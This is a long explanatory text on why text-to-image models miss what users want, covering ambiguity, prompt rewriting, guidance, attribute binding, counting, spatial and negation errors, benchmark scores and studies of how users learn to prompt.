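De Groote and Riccio (2026), in *Artists’ Strategies to Circumvent Representational Biases and Censorship in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied what people do when a model's defaults conflict with the image they want. They asked ten artists from seven countries to choose a subject they expected an image model to get wrong and to describe the picture they had in mind. The artists then worked with Stable Diffusion 3, thinking aloud, for up to ten images each. The platform generated a new image each turn.

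One artist wanted a picture of a café owner tired after a long shift but got smiling, pretty faces that looked like advertising. This default conflicted with the picture's purpose as much as with anyone's identity. Another asked for a female AI researcher and repeatedly got a polished white woman with glasses. Adding "no white person" and "no glasses" didn't remove either. An artist who asked for a gay man got muscular, half-dressed figures, even after writing "fully clothed".

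The successful workarounds were often indirect. The artist who wanted the gay man dressed finally got this by placing him in the mountains in winter. Another artist found that "kimono" produced a cartoon style even when the prompt asked for realism, and got a realistic picture by describing traditional Japanese clothing without using the word. Both had to guess which word or setting the model associated with the look they wanted, since nothing in the interface showed these associations.

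Correcting one default sometimes introduced another. When the artist who had asked for an AI researcher specified that the researcher was Japanese, the office windows went dark, which the artist took as a stereotype about overwork. The café owner smiled and posed when the prompt described her as blonde, but looked serious and busy when it described her as Gambian or Latin American. De Groote and Riccio call these secondary biases. They cast doubt on the assumption, used in the calculation with the icon, that a prompt fixes some attributes and leaves the others alone. Specifying one attribute can change the model's defaults for the rest, so a person who adds a missing detail may have to check the whole picture again.

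Since the artists picked subjects they expected to go wrong, the study can't show how often defaults cause problems in everyday use. It also covered only one model on one website, which had no way to edit an existing picture. It does show how much work a person may have to do when the default is wrong. One artist gave up on an explicitly religious subject before typing anything, fearing the result would be disrespectful.

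### Words with more than one meaning

A prompt can also mislead without leaving anything out. "An elephant and a bird flying" may or may not mean that the elephant is flying. *Is the Elephant Flying?* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2022), an early study of this problem, takes its title from that prompt. Its Text-to-image Ambiguity Benchmark contains 1,200 prompts with 4,690 possible readings. In "the girl looks at the red butterfly and bird", the bird may or may not be red. In "the girl approaches the shelf with a green plate", either the girl or the shelf may have the plate.

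The benchmark also counts "an image of a doctor" as ambiguous, because it doesn't specify the doctor's sex, age or skin colour. It seems better to call these missing details, since the phrase has only one meaning. A careful writer can reword the sentence about the butterfly so that it has one reading, but no wording can specify every detail about a doctor.

With an average of about four readings per prompt, choosing the right one takes roughly 2 bits, far less than the 14 bits of detail missing from the icon. But a wrong reading can do more damage than missing detail. Mehrabi and colleagues mention "a picture of cricket". If a sports club asks for this and gets a picture of an insect, it can't use the picture, whatever the colours. Context settles many such cases. For example, the word "hiking" makes it clear that "boot" means footwear.

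The benchmark concentrated on sentence structure and descriptions of people, and didn't test words with two senses, like "cricket". When a person clarified the intended meaning, two versions of DALL-E from that time produced faithful images more often overall, but not for sentences like the one about the green plate. Some of the failures were therefore in drawing the image rather than in the wording.

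Later studies have compared models' readings of ambiguous prompts with people's, and examined how models interpret pronouns. *CCG Diffusion* (2026) summarizes this research as mainly describing the problem. Ordinary users also have trouble noticing the ambiguity, because each picture shows only one reading. If that reading is the one they meant, they never learn that the prompt had another. The same prompt may then fail the next time, because ambiguous terms can lead to inconsistent images (*T2I-Copilot*, 2025).

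### Knowing it when you see it

Users sometimes know exactly what they want but find it hard to put into words. An ordinary screen can show more than 16 million colours, and "dark green" describes many of them. The secretary could point to the right one on the club's old sign. "Friendly" is even harder to specify, because it describes an effect on the viewer. One person may find an icon friendly because of its thick lines, another because of its rounded corners.

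Wen and colleagues designed their system for people who have visual preferences but can't state them precisely. They describe users who don't know how the model will interpret their words, and a system that lacks information about what those users want. A bigger vocabulary helps with some of this, though professional artists seem to have gained little from theirs in the copying task. The thickness of a line or the exact curve of a boot may be easier for anyone to show than to describe.

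### The gulf of envisioning

Users form their remaining wishes only after they start typing. Design researchers describe the difficulties of using machines with two older terms from the cognitive scientist Donald Norman. The gulf of execution is the gap between what people want to do and the actions the system offers, and the gulf of evaluation is the gap between what the system shows and what the user understands of it. In a drawing program, a secretary who wants a rounded frame has to find the right tool and then see whether it worked.

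Norman broke the use of a machine into seven stages, from setting a goal to judging the result. The second stage, forming an intention, turns a goal like "an icon for the club" into a plan for achieving it. Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues argue in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (2023) that designers could largely take this stage for granted until people began to work by prompt. A prompt box has no tools to find, so the gulf of execution shrinks, but users must work out much of what they want before they see anything. The gulf of envisioning is the distance between their first, rough intention and a prompt written in anticipation of what the model can do with it.

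Subramonyam and colleagues wrote about language models and used a retirement speech as their example, but the argument carries over to images. They divide the gulf into three gaps:

- The *capability gap* is not knowing how to set up the task. The secretary may not realise that an icon needs a simple silhouette to be readable at the size of a fingernail.
- The *instruction gap* is not knowing which words will work. Even if the secretary knows that the icon needs a silhouette, "simple" might remove the detail or might just produce a plainer mountain.
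- The *intentionality gap* is not knowing what to expect of the result. A designer who sketches ten icons finds out along the way what matters. A person who types six words goes straight from the goal to judging a finished picture, with little to judge it against.

The intentionality gap is probably smaller with images than with text for some purposes. The secretary can see at a glance that a sunset is wrong, while finding a weak argument in a long speech takes some reading. But looking at a picture doesn't show what else the model could have drawn, so a secretary who has never seen a good woodland icon may accept a tidier mountain.

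A first picture can do harm as well as good. Subramonyam and colleagues note from earlier psychological research that people tend to fixate on early solutions and make small improvements to them without looking further. They suspect that people with vague intentions are the most susceptible, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this on users of image models. The glossy peak would be a plausible case, since someone who asks for "simpler, and green" accepts the peak and wants only a better version of it.

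Choosing between example images can also help people discover preferences that they couldn't put into words at first, as Wen and colleagues found in a study of 128 people who brought their own creative tasks. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the gulf of envisioning as an open problem, and argues that closing it will take both easier ways to guide models and models that understand their users better.

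A user's goal can also change along the way. If the secretary first wants a boot, then sees a fern in the background of the third picture and decides the fern is better, a score for similarity to the boot would be low even if the next picture were closer to what the secretary now wants.

### Leaving things open on purpose

An incomplete prompt may be what the user intended. Some people type only a few words because they want to be surprised or are exploring without a particular picture in mind. In the creative tasks described earlier, exploring and selecting improve results more than precision does, so specifying all ten attributes would be counterproductive.

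A short prompt can make sense even for people with a goal. Subramonyam and colleagues explain that planning a detailed request is hard work, which may not be worthwhile if an adequate result is enough. In the icon example, a secretary with typical wishes has a one in five chance of success per picture and needs about five quick tries on average. Those could well take less time than writing seventy words about silhouettes and padding. For the secretary who wants woodland and flat colour, the chance is one in 1,200, so adding a few well-chosen words is more practical than repeating the short prompt.

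This defence of short prompts is convincing about effort, but weaker for people who want surprise, because surprise requires a model that varies what the user leaves open. Changing the seed may move the cookie, the plate and the light, but if nearly every cookie is round, someone exploring ideas will get few about shape. The ten artists did have some welcome surprises. One who asked for a café owner was pleased that the model drew a woman without being told to. De Groote and Riccio describe such surprises as rare, but the artists had set out to find stereotypes, which perhaps made them less likely to be pleasantly surprised.

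## What the system does with the user's words

Suppose the hiking club's secretary has settled every open choice and types, "A flat app icon with a dark green boot to the left of three brown trees, and no mountain." The prompt specifies the objects, their colours, number and positions, and one thing to leave out, but the icon could still have a brown boot, four trees or a mountain. Other software may change the wording before the image model receives it, and the image model may then connect the words to the picture incorrectly.

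### Prompt rewriting

In many systems, a language model first rewrites the user's prompt, usually making it much longer. Engineers added this step because they train image models on detailed captions. For DALL-E 3, in 2023, OpenAI replaced most of the short captions written by people with long, model-written ones that described colours, positions and backgrounds. A model trained on such captions works best with prompts that resemble them, so OpenAI had GPT-4 expand short prompts like "App icon for a hiking club".

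OpenAI still has a chat model revise prompts on its developer platform. The documentation's example is a request for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf". In the revised prompt, the otter wears the scarf and both animals are "cute and friendly", in a warm, heartwarming style. The revision settles which animal wears the scarf, which the request left unclear, and adds a mood the request didn't mention.

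The rewriter for Google's Imagen models added far more. In the example in Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, it expanded an 18-word request for a Van Gogh-style painting of a raccoon in formal clothes and a top hat to about 130 words. The new text specified a tuxedo, a crisp white shirt, a bow tie, a dramatic shadow and a background of blue, yellow and green. For a second picture from the same request, the rewriter wrote a different text, with a black jacket instead of the tuxedo. Rewriting can therefore make pictures from the same request differ even before the seed has any effect.

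Some makers try to limit what a rewriter adds. The instructions in *Lens* (2026), a report on an image model of that name, require the rewriter to keep every object, count, colour and relationship that the user stated. It may add a new main subject or setting only if the prompt clearly implies one, and other details only to clarify things like composition, materials and lighting. Under these rules, the rewriter could still add soft morning light to the secretary's icon. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), another model report, criticises rewriters that expand every prompt, because they invent details and drift from what the user wanted. Its own rewriter first works out what the request means and how much to change it.

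### Seeing the rewrite and turning it off

OpenAI returns the revised prompt to developers along with the picture. A person typing into an app sees the revised prompt only if the app's developer displays it. OpenAI's page describes no setting that turns the revision off.

Google let developers switch off Imagen's rewriter, which was on by default, but warned that this might reduce the quality of the images and how well they matched the prompt. Google returned the rewritten text only for prompts of fewer than 30 words, so people who wrote longer prompts could not check how the software had changed them. According to cljdoc, a site that hosts documentation for programmers, Google discontinued the service on June 30, 2026, and its replacement is Gemini's image generation.

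Other companies handle prompt rewriting differently. Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested eight image systems in *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* and reported that Ideogram returns its rewritten prompt, while the 2025 version of Google's Nano Banana doesn't. Venice, a smaller company, makes rewriting optional and advises people who write long, careful prompts to leave it off.

### Pictures of people

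Makers have also tried to counter stereotyped defaults in pictures of people. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) traces the history. In July 2022, OpenAI announced a change to make DALL-E 2 produce more varied people when a prompt gave no race or gender. In December 2023, the researcher Derek Leben extracted instructions from GPT-4 that required it to specify gender and ancestry in image descriptions, with equal probability for different ancestries. That rule had disappeared by the next month. Around the same time, a developer asked DALL-E 3 for a child named Kate cooking with friends. The system rewrote the prompt to describe the children as Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern, and the developer asked whether ethnicity could stay unspecified.

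In February 2024, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people. It explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for prompts where a range was inappropriate. It called some of the results "embarrassing and wrong".

A fixed rule about who appears in a picture is still a guess about what the user wants. It helps a user who is tired of seeing a white bride every time, but hinders one illustrating a particular family or a historical scene. In March 2025 OpenAI wrote that its image generator should follow users' explicit preferences about people. This is sensible, but users still have to know which preferences to state.

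### When rewriting helps and when it doesn't

Expanded prompts often produce more accurate pictures. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) had people judge whether pictures matched prompts from GenEval, an older test with 553 short prompts about such things as the colour, number and position of objects. Flux.1-dev, an open model, matched 73% of the prompts as written and 95% when they were expanded. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large improved from 77% to 93%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the first Nano Banana, from 93% to 97%.

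A rewriter can also do reasoning that the image model can't. In *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) collected 801 very hard prompts, including one for 23 dice whose faces add up to 131. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 met all the requirements in 15% of the tasks. When OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts first, the success rate rose to 33%. It rose from 6.5% to 56% in tasks that required working something out, presumably because the language model could work out the number on each die in advance. It fell from 18% to 12.5% in tasks about space and perspective. PromptEnhancer, a model built for rewriting prompts, made almost no difference overall.

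These tests measured whether the requested things appeared, which isn't quite the same as whether people liked the picture. Google says rewriting gives higher-quality images, but its page has no figures. Hu and colleagues provide some indirect support, since models that scored well on their test also tended to rank high in public votes between pairs of pictures. The match is loose, though. Nano Banana Pro had the best score of any image model but ranked only in the middle in the public votes.

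When a user has a particular picture in mind, every detail that automatic rewriting adds to the prompt is a guess. The image model would have had to fill in those details anyway, so rewriting partly moves the guessing to a language model. But once a guess is in the prompt, the image model can't distinguish it from the user's own words. In a study that Popular AI cites, automatic rewriting removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 when people had to reproduce a given picture.

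The added words may also miss the difficult part of the prompt. *Rethinking Prompt Design for Inference-time Scaling in Text-to-Visual Generation* (2025) points out that standard prompt expansion can't identify which elements are hardest for a model. One of its test prompts describes a farm with a barn "that does not shelter any sheep". Adding detail about the light on the barn would not help the model keep sheep out of it.

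Long prompts can also lose their endings. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1-dev use CLIP's text encoder, which accepts 77 tokens and drops the rest. Kamath and colleagues note that the lost endings of rewritten prompts are mostly about style. A secretary who writes seventy words about an icon and finishes with "no mountain" might lose something more important, although both models have a second text encoder that accepts longer prompts.

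### Guidance

The guidance strength, or weight, sets how strongly the prompt influences the picture. It works through a technique called classifier-free guidance. During training, engineers blank out the caption for a small share of the pictures, so the network learns to estimate noise both with a caption and without one. To make a new picture, the software gets both estimates at every step and combines them:

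guided estimate = ε(x, ∅) + w × [ε(x, c) − ε(x, ∅)]

Here x is the noisy picture at the current step, c is the prompt encoded as vectors, and ∅ is an empty prompt. The network's noise estimate is ε(x, c) with the prompt and ε(x, ∅) without it. The difference in brackets is the change the prompt makes to the estimate, and the guidance weight w multiplies it.

At a weight of w = 0, the prompt has no effect, and at w = 1 the result is the ordinary estimate with the prompt. Weights above 1 exaggerate the prompt's effect. If the estimate for one pixel is 0.20 without the prompt and 0.25 with it, a weight of 6 gives 0.20 + 6 × 0.05 = 0.50.

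Raising the guidance weight usually makes the picture match the prompt better and look crisper. It also reduces variety, and very high weights tend to produce garish colours and distorted shapes. Making two estimates per step roughly doubles the computation, though engineers have trained some newer models to produce the guided result in one pass.

Guidance amplifies whatever change the prompt makes to the network's estimate, including a wrong one. If the words "no mountain" shift the estimate towards a mountain, a higher guidance weight will make the mountain more definite.

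### Colours on the wrong object

A mechanism called attention determines which words influence which parts of the picture. In a common form, the network computes a share for each small patch i of the picture and each token j of the prompt:

share(i, j) = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

The network computes the vector q_i from patch i and the vector k_j from token j, and d is the number of entries in each vector. The sum runs over all tokens m, so the shares for one patch add up to 1. The better q_i and k_j match, the more that token influences that patch. Ideally, "green" has a large share wherever the boot is forming, but the formula also allows it to have a large share among the trees. Researchers use the term "attribute binding" for attaching each property to the right object.

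*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) shows a word influencing the wrong object in a picture of a carrot and an eggplant. With the prompt "an orange carrot", the word "carrot" mostly influenced the carrot. With "a purple carrot", its influence moved to the eggplant, because the eggplant was purple. *Color Bind* (2025) found a related fault in which colour words such as "pink" influenced the wrong object. To correct this, it finds where each object's word acts in a simplified prompt and forces the colour word to act in the same place.

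The text encoder may cause some of the colour errors. CLIP can often match a caption to its picture without tracking which colour belongs to which object. *CCG Diffusion* added placement instructions to the prompt. This improved colour results only about a third as much for Stable Diffusion, which uses CLIP, as for Sana, whose text encoder is a language model. Correcting the attention directly helped Stable Diffusion more. These results are consistent with CLIP's vectors carrying too little information about which colour goes with which object, but the two models also differ in other ways.

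Binding errors are the mildest of the four recurring errors in recent models, which assign most colours and materials to the right objects. Kamath and colleagues found that many of the remaining mistakes occur when a prompt gives different objects different properties, as the secretary's prompt did with its green boot and brown trees.

### Wrong counts

Counting fails for a different reason. A plain diffusion model works on the whole picture at once and has no step that counts objects, so a request for twenty cream pitchers rarely produces exactly twenty.

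*Same Layout, Different Count* (2026) tested how the number in a prompt affects how many objects five open models draw, changing only that number and keeping the starting noise the same. For requests between two and eight, the larger number produced more objects in 80–99% of the image pairs whose object counts differed. Past ten, changing the number altered the count about as much as a new seed would, and in no consistent direction.

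When a prompt asks for a large number of objects, the noise seems to determine how many the model draws. Changing the fine-grained noise changed the number of objects even when the overall layout stayed the same. When the researchers supplied a layout with the requested number of objects, the models drew that number far more often. The models can therefore draw large groups, but the number word alone doesn't produce the right arrangement.

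The secretary's three trees are in the range where the number affects the image. A badge with one star for each of 24 members would be much less likely to come out right.

### Wrong positions

Models can also fail to arrange objects as the prompt describes. *Data-Driven Loss Functions for Inference-Time Optimization in Text-to-Image* (2025) describes three ways this happens: the model puts an object in the wrong place, leaves it out, or fuses it with another. Given the prompt "a vase above a fire hydrant", none of the methods the researchers compared with their own drew the vase.

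CLIP's vectors represent position particularly poorly. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) tested whether CLIP could match a picture to its original caption rather than a copy with one word changed. CLIP chose correctly 62% of the time when the changed word was a colour, but only 34% of the time when it was a spatial relation, which is worse than chance (50%).

Image models can learn to put objects in the positions a prompt describes. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) trained models from scratch on pictures of two objects in stated positions. All the models became nearly perfect at this task, even when the words were replaced with random vectors. Models given random vectors used one part of the network to pick up the spatial relation and another to pick up each object's properties, while models using T5, a text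 encoder already trained on ordinary language, got both from the vector of a single token.

Large commercial models have to learn thousands of objects and relations from much messier captions, which presumably don't often mention which object is to the left of another. The training text and the encoder are therefore more likely causes of placement errors than the basic design. Even good models make these errors often. Kamath and colleagues found that Qwen-Image drew the requested objects 99% of the time but put them in the right relative positions only 60% of the time.

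### "No mountain" and other unwanted mentions

When Huang and colleagues asked the open model OmniGen2 for a bathroom with "no horse anywhere in the scene", it drew a horse. The instruction should have been easy to follow, since bathrooms rarely contain horses.

*NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of negation with matched prompts, such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". Nine of eleven models did worse on the negated version. Accuracy on colours fell from 85% to 31%, while accuracy on whether objects were near or far apart fell only from 46% to 43%. In 41.5% of the failed statements, the picture showed what the prompt had excluded. The rest failed for other reasons, such as a missing object.

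Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, used prompts like "a desk without a lamp". Other AI models scored how clearly the lamp appeared, from 0 to 1, and the team calculated

sensitivity = presence when requested − presence when negated

A model that always drew the lamp on request and never drew it otherwise would score 1. Three open models scored at most 0.038, while GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image reached about 0.09. The models mostly failed by drawing the lamp even when told to leave it out. They almost never reversed the instruction by drawing it only when told to leave it out. The scores probably understate how well the models handle negation, because an object that a model draws only faintly on request also pulls the score towards zero.

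#### Why mentioning a thing makes it appear

The explanation with the most direct evidence is that the image model treats a mentioned object much like a requested one. Huang and colleagues examined attention in three open models, using pairs of prompts that either mentioned an object or requested it. One pair compared "His vest is as green as a cucumber" with a version in which the man holds a cucumber. The picture for the first prompt showed a cucumber on the man's head. Across all pairs, the words for an object received 83–90% as much attention when it was only mentioned as when it was requested. Words like "no", "imagines" and "like", which should keep the object out of the scene, received less attention than ordinary words.

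The unwanted object also appeared more often when its words received more attention. In Flux.1-dev, the error rate rose from 44% in the group with the least attention to 77% in the group with the most. This correlation held in all three models, but it doesn't prove that attention causes the error.

The evidence is mixed on whether better text encoders help image models handle negation. *SpaceVLM* (2025) removed the unwanted concept from CLIP's vector before an image model received it, and accuracy on negated prompts rose by up to 37%. But that model used one vector for the whole prompt, whereas Stable Diffusion uses one per token. When Elfatairy and colleagues gave an old version of Stable Diffusion a text encoder trained to handle negation, accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%. A better encoder alone may not help much if the image model has never learned to use its output.

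#### What works better than "no"

Commercial systems handle simple negation well. In tests by Huang and colleagues, GPT-Image-1.5, Ideogram and Nano Banana drew what the prompt had excluded in at most 12% of pictures, compared with 34–64% for the open models. Those prompts came from templates, however. When the team used negated prompts written by real people, the excluded thing appeared in 60% of the pictures across all eight systems.

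Rewriting the prompt reduces the problem mainly when the rewriter deletes the word for the unwanted thing, as Ideogram's often did. The Qwen team's rewriter tended to keep the word and state that the thing was absent, which raised Qwen-Image's error rate from 64% to 81%.

Deleting "no mountain" from the prompt wouldn't be enough for the secretary, because the icon is for hiking and the model might draw a mountain by default. Describing what should be there instead, such as flat woodland behind the boot, is probably safer.

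Another option is a separate box for a negative prompt, which Google offered with Imagen. If a user types "mountain" in such a box, open diffusion models typically replace the empty prompt ∅ in the guidance formula with the vectors for that word. Each step then pushes the picture away from mountains, so the network doesn't have to interpret the word "no".

Training on people's preferences doesn't automatically fix these errors. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model that learned from about 5 million votes, each between two pictures. It captures quality, composition and beauty, but doesn't explicitly check whether a picture follows the prompt. The training method therefore adds one score for including what the user asked for and another that penalises unwanted additions.

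### Scores on prompt-following tests

Models have largely outgrown GenEval. In the human review by Kamath and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image matched 96.7% of GenEval's prompts when the prompts were rewritten first. The test's automatic grader had also become unreliable. Without rewriting, it gave the same model 75.4%, while people judged 93.1% of the pictures correct. *EPIC* (2026) reports a similar problem. Of 227 pictures that GenEval's grader had failed, GPT-5.5 judged that 190 met the requirements. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) also treats DPG-Bench, an older test with long prompts, as saturated, and warns that rankings on both tests can differ greatly from people's preferences.

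GenEval 2, Kamath and colleagues' replacement for GenEval, has 800 prompts, each with three to ten requirements for objects, properties, numbers or relations. Qwen-Image with prompt rewriting got the most prompts entirely right, at 35.8%, and met 85.3% of the individual requirements.

The two figures are compatible because a long prompt gives the model many chances to make a mistake. If each requirement had an independent 85.3% chance of success, a prompt with k requirements would have a 0.853^k chance. Averaged over prompts with three to ten requirements, that is about 38%, close to the actual result. The secretary's prompt has six requirements (boot, trees, two colours, number and position), so its chance would be 0.853^6, or about 39%, before counting the mountain. Actual success rates fall faster than the formula predicts as prompts get longer, and were close to zero at the highest levels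 of complexity.

Newer systems do better, but it is easy to write prompts they fail on. On GenOlympiad prompts that had not been rewritten, Nano Banana Pro met all the requirements in 23.9% of tasks and Nano Banana 2 in 12.4%. Scores for OpenAI's image models rose with each release, from 5.2% for GPT-Image-1 to 14.9% for GPT-Image-2.5. GPT-6 Astra, a general OpenAI model that drew the pictures by writing code, reached 40.5%, though its pictures were less attractive. Hu and colleagues chose the prompts for their difficulty, so these scores don't show how well the systems handle ordinary requests.

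Professional raters in *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) judged the best models much less harshly than the strict tests did. On a scale from 1 to 10 for how well pictures matched their prompts, GPT Image 2 averaged 8.96 and Nano Banana 2 averaged 8.76, while the original Qwen-Image averaged 3.04. The ratings allow for partial success, whereas the strict tests fail a picture for a single wrong detail. The strict tests are more useful to someone who needs every detail to be right, but the ratings are probably closer to how most people would judge a picture for a party invitation.

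### Why a high score can miss what the user wants

Unlike users' prompts, test prompts state everything the writer wants. GenEval 2 includes combinations like "a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo", and a model that produces an image matching those words has done all the tester wanted.

Rewriting prompts widens the difference between matching the prompt and matching what the user intended. When a test uses a rewriter, its graders still compare the picture with the original prompt. That is fair, but details the rewriter adds don't lower the score unless they contradict the prompt. If the prompt asks for a raccoon in "formal clothes", a raccoon in a tuxedo gets full marks even if the user was imagining a Victorian frock coat.

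Some automatic scores tend to be higher for pictures with unwanted additions. Huang and colleagues compared pairs of pictures made by the same model from the same prompt. Only one picture in each pair wrongly included an object mentioned in the prompt. CLIPScore, which compares the picture with the prompt, and two scores trained on human preferences were each higher for the wrong picture in 64–66% of the pairs. A developer who used such scores to choose between models could pick the one that adds more unwanted objects.

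A low score can mislead as well. A strict test would fail the secretary's icon for having a fourth tree, which the club might never notice, and would count that mistake as heavily as an unwanted mountain. The tests also cover only the first picture, so they don't show whether the secretary could remove the fourth tree with one more request, or whether the boot would stay green afterwards.

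## What users learn from repeated attempts

Suppose the hiking club's secretary gets a poor icon from the first prompt and a good one from the fifth. The secretary may have learned which words the model responds to, or may just have been lucky, since each picture starts from new random noise and the best of five pictures will usually be better than the first. Studying each result and carefully revising the prompt is worthwhile if people learn from it. If they mostly get lucky, they could instead request twenty pictures at once and pick the best.

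Most of the evidence comes from models released between 2022 and 2024, and in nearly all of it, each prompt produced a picture from scratch.

### How far luck alone can go

Suppose a picture's similarity to the goal varies randomly around an average μ with standard deviation σ, following the bell-shaped normal distribution. Someone who learns nothing, makes n attempts and keeps the best one can expect

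average score of the best of n = μ + c(n) × σ

where c(n) is 0.56 for two attempts, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. The first attempt scores μ on average, so the best of five beats it by 1.16 standard deviations without any learning. A study that compares people's first attempts with their best ones will therefore find improvement even if nobody learned anything.

In the copying test, the best of participants' five attempts scored 23% higher on DreamSim than their first. Vafa and colleagues tested how much of this gain people could have made without looking at their results. They gave GPT-4o only the first prompt from each of 100 sessions and had it write new versions without seeing the goal or any of the pictures. They then generated a picture from each version and kept the score of the closest one. This blind method achieved 52% of the participants' improvement with as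 many rewrites as they had, and 87% with twenty.

The scoring was fair to both GPT-4o and people because neither could score an improvement below zero. When all of GPT-4o's versions did worse than the original prompt, the team counted the improvement as zero. A person's best attempt couldn't be worse than their first, because the first was one of the five attempts counted.

The gain from extra rewrites is also close to what luck predicts. Counting the original prompt, going from four rewrites to twenty increases the number of draws from 5 to 21, which raises c by 62%, from 1.16 to 1.89. GPT-4o's improvement rose by 67%, from 52% to 87% of the human improvement. By the same arithmetic, blind rewriting would need about fifty draws to match what people achieved in five, so the participants were doing something useful that GPT-4o wasn't.

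Still, 52% is an imperfect measure of luck. The team asked GPT-4o for "more detailed" variations, and adding detail may generally help when the goal image came from a detailed caption, which would raise the figure. A writer who can't see the goal will also add many wrong details, which would lower it. Resubmitting the first prompt unchanged with new seeds would have isolated the effect of random noise.

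Comparing the first attempt with the fifth avoids the problem, because neither picture is chosen for being the best. Judges found the fifth picture closer to the goal in 62% of cases, which is therefore better evidence of learning. The figure ranged from 51% for SD3-large to 74% for Photon-flash, with standard errors of about 4 points, so persistence probably helps more with some models than with others.

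Average similarity also rose for the eight models outside the DALL-E family, from 0.639 on the first attempt to 0.683 on the third and 0.695 on the fifth. Luck alone is unlikely to explain a higher average, so people did seem to learn something, mostly in the first three attempts.

They didn't learn much, though. If scores follow a normal distribution, a 62% success rate means the average score rose by about 0.43 standard deviations between the first attempt and the fifth. Keeping the best of five random pictures would raise it by 1.16 standard deviations. Disagreement among judges pulls the 62% towards 50%, so the true rise may be somewhat larger, but the secretary would probably still gain more from choosing the best picture than from rewording the prompt.

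### Improvement with the luck removed

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* reports a much larger experiment that removed most of the effect of chance by testing each prompt ten times. In December 2023, the researchers recruited people in the United States through Prolific and asked each to recreate one of 15 stock pictures, including marketing images, graphic designs and photographs of architecture. None of the pictures came from the models being tested, so the models may have been unable to reproduce some of them.

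The team randomly assigned each participant to DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with automatic prompt rewriting, without telling them which. Participants had 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts. They earned $4, plus $8 if their best picture ranked in the top fifth. The team preregistered its hypotheses, and the final analysis covers 1,893 people and 18,560 prompts.

For every prompt, the team generated ten pictures, measured each one's CLIP similarity to the target, and averaged the results. Averaging cuts the noise to about a third, so a mediocre prompt that happened to produce one good picture would still get a mediocre score.

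Prompts improved even on this stricter measure, but only slightly. Scores rose by about 0.0011 per attempt with DALL-E 2 and 0.0021 with DALL-E 3, which adds up to roughly 0.12 and 0.23 standard deviations between the first prompt and the tenth.

With both models, the second prompt scored worse on average than the first. The team had told participants that the model remembered nothing between prompts, but many wrote second prompts that referred back to the first, such as the secretary's "simpler, and green". They rarely did so again, and scores recovered from the third prompt on. So part of what people learned was how the system worked, and that lesson would be different in a chat app that keeps earlier messages.

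The team also found that people's best prompts beat their first ones in every group, and took this as evidence of learning. Averaging removes most of the random variation from the noise, but the evidence is still weak, because someone who reworded a prompt at random ten times would also write a few versions better than the first. The steady rise from one attempt to the next is more convincing evidence of learning.

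In *ArtWhisperer*, the online game from spring 2023, about 2,250 players wrote prompts for 191 targets and saw a similarity score from 0 to 100 after each prompt. The game fixed the random seed for each target, so the same prompt always produced the same picture and a player's score could change only if the words did. Average scores rose from 51.9 on players' first prompts to 70.3 on their last.

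A single edit, however, was only slightly more likely to raise the score than to lower it. Edits raised the score 48.6% of the time, left it within a point 10.2% of the time, and lowered it about 41% of the time. That slight advantage can add up over the nine or so prompts that players typically wrote. But players could stop whenever they liked, and a high score is a good reason to stop, so the rise to 70.3 overstates how much their prompting improved.

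Players also had a score, which ordinary users like the secretary don't get. It showed them whether an edit had moved the picture closer to the target, even when they couldn't see why. The score was an imperfect guide, with a correlation of 0.58 with people's own ratings of their pictures.

The game's designers used the scores to estimate how many prompts a target takes. They divided the scores into five bands and counted how often a prompt in one band led to a prompt in another. If P(i → j) is the share of prompts in band i whose successor fell in band j, the expected number of further prompts from band i is

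T(i) = 1 + Σ_j P(i → j) × T(j)

with T = 0 for the top band, which starts at 81. By this measure, players needed the fewest prompts for pictures of famous people and landmarks, cities and nature, and the most for fantasy and AI-generated art. The formula assumes that only the latest score matters. A player who scores 50 on the eighth prompt has the same prospects as one who scores 50 on the first, so the estimate leaves no room for players who get better at revising as they go.

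### Writing for a better model

People also learn what a particular model can do. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, participants using DALL-E 3 got closer to the target than those using DALL-E 2, by 0.0164 in cosine similarity (95% interval 0.0104 to 0.0224), or 0.19 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, a random prompt from a DALL-E 3 user would score higher than a random one from a DALL-E 2 user with the same target about 55% of the time.

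The DALL-E 3 users also wrote prompts that were 24% longer than the other group's. Nouns and adjectives made up about the same share of the words in both groups, so the extra length was probably description rather than padding. DALL-E 3's lead grew over the ten attempts. That would be expected if people were adapting, since they wrote their first prompts before seeing any results.

The team later ran both groups' prompts through both models to separate the model's effect from the prompts' effect. The table shows average similarity relative to DALL-E 2 users' prompts run on DALL-E 2.

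| | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
| Prompts written for DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

The total gain splits into two steps. Write Q(m, p) for the average quality of prompts written for model p and run on model m:

Q(3, 3) − Q(2, 2) = [Q(3, 2) − Q(2, 2)] + [Q(3, 3) − Q(3, 2)]

Running unchanged prompts on the better model produced a gain of 0.0084, or 51% of the total. The prompts that people wrote once they had the better model added another 0.0079, or 48%. The percentages don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

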